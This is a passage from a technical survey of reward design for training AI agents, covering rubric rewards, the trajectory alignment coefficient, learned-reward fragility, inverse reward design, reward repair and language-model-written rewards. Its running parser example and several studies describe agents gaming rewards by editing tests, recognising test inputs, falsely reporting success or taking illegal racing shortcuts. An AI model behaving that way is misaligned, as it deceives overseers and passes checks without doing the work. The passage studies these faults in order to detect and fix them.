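MetaRubric's gains over ordinary GRPO are large, but changing the training algorithm without using MetaRubric gives most of the same improvement. The remaining differences of 0.2 to 1.8 points could be chance, since each result comes from only one training run. MetaRubric also requires a second version of each prompt with one fact changed, extra scores for every criterion, and a reference panel.

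The final rubric helped little by itself. On the hard part of HealthBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 before training, 9.0 after training from scratch on the final rubric, and 13.0 with the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the mistakes the policy is making at the time. If so, developers can't expect a rubric revised during one training run to work as well in the next.

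Giving more weight to criteria on which the attempts in a group disagree can also lower scores. When Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this scheme, it scored 27.0 in medicine late in training, compared with 28.2 with unchanged weights. They suspect that it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

### Rubrics for agent trajectories

The experiments on grouping, dropout, RubricArmor and MetaRubric all graded written answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test on agents. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps that an agent operates by writing code.

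For each task, the grader (GPT-5.4) proposes criteria from the instructions and adds more after reading each of six attempts. It drops any criterion that every attempt met, because such a criterion can't help to rank them. If an attempt passes $p$ of the criteria that apply to it and fails $f$, its reward is

$$r = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

The grader also identifies the steps responsible for each verdict, and training concentrates the advantage on those steps instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed. The agent was not trained on the banking tasks, which involve a simulated customer.

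| Training reward | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, harder | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| One fixed rubric for all tasks | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| New rubrics for each task | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New rubrics and credit for steps | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| The same, with the agent's own model as grader | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

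Training on rubrics worked at least as well as training on the tests that later measured success, which is encouraging for tasks without such tests. The agent was satisfying about 95% of the fixed rubric within 25 steps, so the rubric stopped being informative early. But random rewards also raised the standard score, to 74.0, so part of every gain doesn't come from the criteria. Training on rubrics beat training on the tests by only 1.6 points on the harder tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

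Suppose trajectory B beats its group's average and has three steps of equal length. Finding the fault meets a criterion, the false report fails one, and the test edit meets "test passes" but fails "tests untouched". Under the paper's formula, finding the fault gets twice the usual reinforcement and the false report gets none. The edit gets the usual amount, because it meets one criterion and fails another. Giving credit for steps can therefore protect good steps in a bad attempt, but it can't fix a rubric in which cheating meets some criteria and fails others.

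The formula also allows passes on minor criteria to offset a critical failure. An attempt that passes nine minor criteria and fails a critical one scores 0.8. The results measure task completion, so they don't show whether training on rubrics made the agent more honest.

Grading cost $1,607 for 9,600 attempts, or about 17 cents each. Using the agent's own model as the grader cut this to $316. In a check with one grading call per attempt, that model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. To counter this leniency in training, the researchers graded each attempt three times and counted a criterion as met only if it passed all three times.

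Software repairs can be scored with a rubric without running the code. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore a project's code and write a checklist for the repair, then used the checklist to choose among candidate repairs on SWE-bench Verified. The chosen repairs solved 54.2% of tasks with one Qwen model and 40.6% with another, at least 3.5 points more than the best alternative they compared. The checklist scores the finished repair, so it could miss a false report or damage done elsewhere during the work.

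Rubrics that score an agent's steps can make the opposite mistake. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) generates criteria for each software problem, which can specify the relevant files and functions, the kind of change to make, and the number of steps to take. A good repair in an unexpected place would lose marks under such criteria. *TRCA* (2026) is less prescriptive about the steps. It gives credit when a step reveals information that matters to the task and takes credit away when the environment can't carry out an action. An agent could still earn credit for information it never uses.

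*Dr.Credit* (2026) describes the usual rubric reward for research agents as scoring only the final answer, no matter how many searches the agent ran first. An agent that guessed correctly would earn the same reward as one that read its sources.

Some requirements work better as conditions than as parts of a summed score. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, applies its rubric only to attempts that finish properly. An attempt that runs out of space gets −0.5, regardless of what it did before. A finished attempt loses 0.6 if the reasoning in its final response is empty, because a model could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by leaving its reasoning out. The penalty applies only when the reasoning is empty, so one sentence of filler would avoid it.

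## Testing and repairing a reward before relying on it

A designer can look for gaps in a reward before training any agent on it. The easiest way is to collect a few attempts, rank them by hand and compare that ranking with the reward's. The attempts should include some planted cheats, because an honest agent's attempts may not contain any.

### Ranking a few attempts by hand

In the date-parser task, a maintainer might put trajectory A (repairs the parser) first and D (stops honestly) second, with B (edits the test) and C (recognises the test's input) tied for last. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with such a ranking. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares the two orders pair by pair:

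$$\text{alignment} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The reward "test passes" correctly ranks A above D, but it also ranks B and C above D and gives them the same score as A. That gives $-1/\sqrt{15}$, or −0.26. The table compares this with the three longer lists of criteria considered earlier for the same task.

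| Reward | Same order | Opposite order | Tied only by the reward | Tied only by the person | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Five original criteria | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Seven criteria (two easy to fake) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Two criteria (other dates parse, report true) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A reward can have a perfect coefficient and still be incomplete. Suppose the designer adds an attempt that repairs the parser, breaks another part of the program and admits it. The two-criterion reward gives this attempt full marks. If the maintainer ranks it below D but above B and C, the coefficient drops from 1.00 to 0.71. The test can reveal only faults that affect the sampled attempts, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing attempts that behave very differently. They produced theirs by partly training agents on different rewards.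 In Hungry Thirsty, the grid world that Booth and colleagues used to study experts' rewards, coefficients from 12 attempts closely tracked those from 1,200.

Some faults appear only when the person also ranks gambles. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Most people would agree with that order. But a car with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably prefer the parked car. With the gamble included, there are six pairs and one is in the wrong order, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

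The coefficient also gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. Suppose a designer ranks 20 attempts, and the reward orders every pair correctly except those involving one attempt in which the agent cheated, which should come last but scores highest. Only 19 of the 190 pairs are wrong and the coefficient is 0.80, yet an agent that maximised this reward would learn to cheat. The designer should also check which attempts score highest.

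Muslimani and colleagues prove that two harmless changes to the reward, rescaling it and adding a potential-based bonus, leave the coefficient unchanged. The proof applies to tasks that continue indefinitely and assumes that the attempts in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

### Whether the coefficient helps designers

The 2025 study showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners a ranking of 12 attempts at Hungry Thirsty, with videos of each, and asked them to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards. With no other help, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and just over half of them did no better than chance. When they could also see each reward's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised this only to 95%. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the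 coefficient. The researchers had derived the ranking from the task's true measure of success, so it was equivalent to one from an expert who made no mistakes.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, which was to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better landing in each of the 15 pairs of video clips that participants saw. All participants could check whether their reward gave the preferred clip a higher return, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

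The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The published average and standard error for the group of five imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never worked. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload but still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others.

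The researchers therefore also had a program find the weights. The coefficient moves in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

$$\text{average of } \; y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two attempts, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function responds to the difference between the returns. With 148 comparisons, this method produced agents that landed on the pad 70% of the time. The usual Bradley–Terry loss gave 50%, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulator's standard reward gave 100%, so the comparisons did not recover everything the designers had put into that reward.

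When the reward strongly favours the wrong attempt, that pair still has a strong corrective effect on training under the Bradley–Terry loss, but little effect under Soft-TAC, because the tanh curve is nearly flat there. This helped in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the goal was fast driving and the program had to find the weight on progress along the track. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, pairs that the reward couldn't fit kept the weight at 0.5. Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, and the average best lap fell from 278 to 271 seconds.

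Muslimani and colleagues attribute the pairs that Soft-TAC ignores to human error or to context that the features don't capture. That missing context could be what the designer needs to find. In both their user study and their linear rewards, they assume that the available features are sufficient. If "test passes" is the only feature of the parser task, no weight on it can raise the coefficient above 0.26. When even the best weights leave clear preferences unsatisfied, the designer should read those pairs before treating them as noise.

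### Training a fresh agent on a learned reward

Ranking a sample can miss faults in a learned reward, because the agent may later reach situations that the sample doesn't include. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests for such faults by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. Earlier work had mostly judged the result by how well the original agent performed. In the usual method of learning from comparisons, that agent develops together with the reward model. Its attempts supply the comparisons that improve the reward model, which then trains the agent further.

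In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the researchers varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, up to 8 million steps in total. They kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent performed better but the fresh agents performed worse.

A likely reason is that a well-practised agent supplies mostly good clips. Clips in a dataset from the 8-million-step setting were concentrated at high true reward, while those in a dataset from the 1-million-step setting covered the whole range. A new agent starts by moving badly, and the first reward model had few clips of bad movement to learn from. The original agent had passed through that stage while the reward model was still changing, so its success didn't show that the final reward model could train a new agent to do the task.

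A second experiment used two rooms joined by a doorway, with a true reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely went into the outer room, so the reward models had few comparisons from there and sometimes gave it a high reward by accident. Some fresh agents ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these accidental high rewards, and every fresh agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents had performed equally well with one reward model or five, so the problem could not be detected from their performance alone.

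Both environments were simple, and the effect of extra practice didn't appear in the researchers' grid worlds. The researchers could measure the true reward, but a designer who can't would have to examine what the fresh agents do, for example by ranking their attempts by hand. For a language-model agent, the test requires another training run. Training a fresh agent with a different algorithm can also reveal that a designer has fitted a written reward to one algorithm, as happened in the study by Booth and colleagues.

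### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a well-tested reward can fail in a setting its author never imagined. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted rather than as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on land with only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives into it.

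The method assumes that an author tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the author wrote and $w$ a guess at the weights they really wanted. Then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\; w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot would encounter on average if it followed the written reward in the author's test settings. The product $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is the value of that behaviour under the guess. A larger $\beta$ means more confidence in the author's skill. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each guess:

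$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\; w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of the guess before the robot sees the written reward. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all the rewards the author could have written, so a guess does not become more probable just by giving every behaviour a high reward.

Alice's test settings contained no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the fraction, and the robot's uncertainty about that weight does not change. The robot does learn about the grass weight, because a different value would have led to different behaviour in the tests.

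Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the dirt route takes ten steps, and a shortcut takes six, two of them across lava. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or +10 points.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If 0 | If +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
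| Shortcut | −26 | −6 | +14 | −6 | −26 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut, while one that maximises the worst-case reward stays on the dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their inference with this kind of cautious planning. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which develops the method further, lists several ways to plan cautiously. The agent can consider the worst case for each state or for a whole trajectory, or compare each state's reward with that of a set of baseline features.

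The same reasoning applies when two signs of success stop agreeing. In another of the 2017 tests, two sensors always agreed during the design stage, but later one sensor read some squares as grass and the other read them as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In the parser task, "test passes" and "the parser works" may always coincide while the agent can't edit the tests. If the agent later gets permission to edit them, the written reward is equally good evidence for either goal, so a cautious agent would choose trajectory A, which satisfies both.

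The method needs as input the settings the reward's author had in mind and the other rewards that were plausible. It also assumes that the written reward worked well in those settings. If Alice's reward was already wrong on grass, the method would assign high probability to rewards that share her mistake. The normalising term $Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation because each possible reward requires solving a separate planning problem, so the researchers approximated it. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a new paved road. It could ask for help instead, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as another use of the uncertainty.

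### Learning a correction from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with written rewards that already produce bad behaviour in the settings they were written for. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, so it can change the reward for a few kinds of step and leave the rest alone. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward, asks for comparisons and updates $g$ to minimise

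$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{already right}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2 + g(\tau^-)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2\big]$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the preferred attempt in a pair and $\tau^-$ is the other attempt. $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss for the repaired reward. The second term keeps the correction small on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. The third term applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It keeps the correction small on the preferred attempt, so that the correction falls on the other attempt.

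In the parser task, the reward "test passes" gives B 1 point and D 0, but a person prefers D. Raising D's reward above 1 would correct the ranking, but it would also make giving up worth more than repairing the parser. Lowering B's reward below 0 corrects the ranking without this side effect. Lowering rewards suits a written reward that is too generous to bad behaviour. The two added terms weaken with each additional pair that the written reward ranks correctly, so the method can still raise rewards that are too low.

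Each comparison is between an attempt by the newly trained agent and one by a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations. The method samples $k$ attempts from each and compares every attempt from one with every attempt from the other, for $k^2$ comparisons a round. The tests used four simulators, most of which were also used in the work on proxies and capability.

| Simulator | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
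|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | 361 |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of journey time | 361 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better agents than every alternative in three of the simulators, and in traffic they did as well as a reward learned from scratch. No alternative ended up better than repair in any simulator with the budgets tested. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the tomato grid and 12,482 in the pandemic simulator. Even after 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, the reward learned from scratch still gave the agent credit for every visit to a tomato, not just the first watering, so the agent stayed on one tomato and left the others dry.

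The reference policy matters because an agent's own attempts may all share the same fault. A competing method also learned a correction but compared only attempts by the current agent. In the tomato grid, that agent always headed for the sprinkler and passed the same few tomatoes on the way. The comparisons taught it to value those tomatoes more, so it never explored the rest of the grid. Likewise, if the parser agent edits the test in every attempt, comparing its attempts can teach it only which edit people dislike least, so the designer has to add an attempt like A or D.

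The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since the method matched or beat the alternatives even when the researchers started with a random one. The two added terms were necessary because, without them, training raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied its mediocre behavior. Keeping the agent close to the reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, worked less well here than repairing the reward. The researchers' explanation is that the reference policies didn't perform well enough for that approach.

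All the labels came from a program that knew the true reward and occasionally chose the worse attempt. Labelling 6,241 pairs by hand would be tedious, but a person could get the same pairs by ranking the 158 attempts behind them. In the retraining test, the repaired rewards reliably trained new agents. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but performance eventually declined in the glucose simulator, so an agent that optimises harder can still find faults that the repair missed.

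### Rewards written by language models

Developers can also ask a language model to write the reward as a program. Many such systems train an agent on each candidate reward, measure the result and ask the model for a better version. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises this process as a tree search and reports better results than earlier methods on 17 tasks in robot movement and manipulation. But the search needs a measure of success, such as how often the robot completes the task. If that measure is "test passes", the search will favour whichever reward makes the test pass most often, whether the agent fixes the code or cheats.

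*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for such a measure. The instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each round, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten rewards. A filter kept the five with the highest alignment coefficients, based on comparisons from earlier rounds, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using driving data and video. A person described what was wrong with the best agent, and GPT-4o used this description in the next round.

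The table shows ten runs of each version, with four rounds per run. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five agents trained with an expert reward. That reward came from GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent, which can beat top human players.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
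| One reward per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, but with feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human feedback made the largest difference to whether agents followed the rules. Some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, even though the instruction mentioned "standard motorsport racing rules", so the evaluation had to count time off the track.

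The judge agreed with human experts on 74% of comparisons, close to the 79% on which the experts agreed with one another. When it had only the video, its agreement with the experts fell to 63%, so it may miss faults that don't appear in the driving data. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the judge's later choices reliably and each run collected only ten per round.

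Writing ten rewards also gives less variety than it seems to. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in each generated reward to match the best one, the rewards' correlation with it rose to nearly 1. The rewards mostly combined the same components in different proportions. A factor that the model omits from one candidate is therefore likely to be missing from the others, and a filter or judge that only selects among them can't add it.

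Some instructions depend on what the agent has already done. In a simulated rescue, for example, an agent must deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. A reward based only on the present state and action doesn't account for the last delivery, so Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write two rewards. One scores the agent's choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores how the agent carries it out. The table compares this with a single reward. Among agents that completed the task, it gives the share that also followed the instructions as well as possible.

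| Task | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first, avoid hazards | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household: alternate objects, avoid a stool | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a set order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

In the rescue and household tasks, the single rewards often relied on variables that didn't exist or used the agent's location as a proxy for the last delivery. A single reward could in principle express the kitchen instruction, but only one candidate did. Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and kitchen agents also rated the two-level versions higher for following the instructions overall.

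Qian and colleagues filtered the rewards by checking that the code ran and that the trained agent completed the task. These checks catch programming errors and rewards that distract the agent from its task, but not rewards that ignore part of the instructions. About three in ten of the two-level rescue rewards that passed still fell short of the instructions.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) introduced EARS, a method for writing a reward without running an agent. Two language models, one playing the person with the goal and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a short list of measurable features. EARS then invents attempts by choosing a random total for each feature, and asks which of two attempts is better. For a pandemic, the choice might be between fewer critical cases under a long,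 strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The answers determine the feature weights, much as in Shi and Knox's procedure.

The researchers tested EARS on the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators, with two true rewards for each. They scored each resulting reward by its alignment coefficient with the true reward over 500 real attempts. A language model answered the questions using a description of the goal that a careful person could have written. For a glucose reward that prioritised health, EARS reached 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a model that wrote the whole reward directly from the same description. EARS did better in nearly all settings, but on one traffic reward it scored about zero, while direct writing scored 0.27.

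A more detailed description of the goal didn't reliably help a model that wrote the reward directly. For the health-focused glucose reward, the coefficient was 0.16 with no description and only 0.21 with one based on the true reward's code. For a simpler traffic reward, which counted only average speed, the same change raised the coefficient from 0.67 to 1.00. Turning trade-offs into numbers may be harder than stating them, which would explain why asking for one comparison at a time works better.

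The questions can correct a bad weight, but the quality of the answers depends on how well the judge understands the goal. Even when the judge also had the more detailed description, EARS reached only 0.32 on one pandemic reward and 0.20 on one traffic reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tested whether people can answer such questions sensibly, which may be hard because many of the invented attempts could never happen. They also didn't train any agents on the finished rewards, and the 500 attempts came from agents learning from the true reward, which gave them no incentive to look for exploits.

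The invented attempts can't reveal a missing feature either. If the list for the parser task includes "test passes" and "lines changed" but nothing about the state of the test file, no question can cover whether editing the test is acceptable. Scoring trajectories A and B with the finished reward would show that the feature is missing, but someone would have to write those two attempts by hand.
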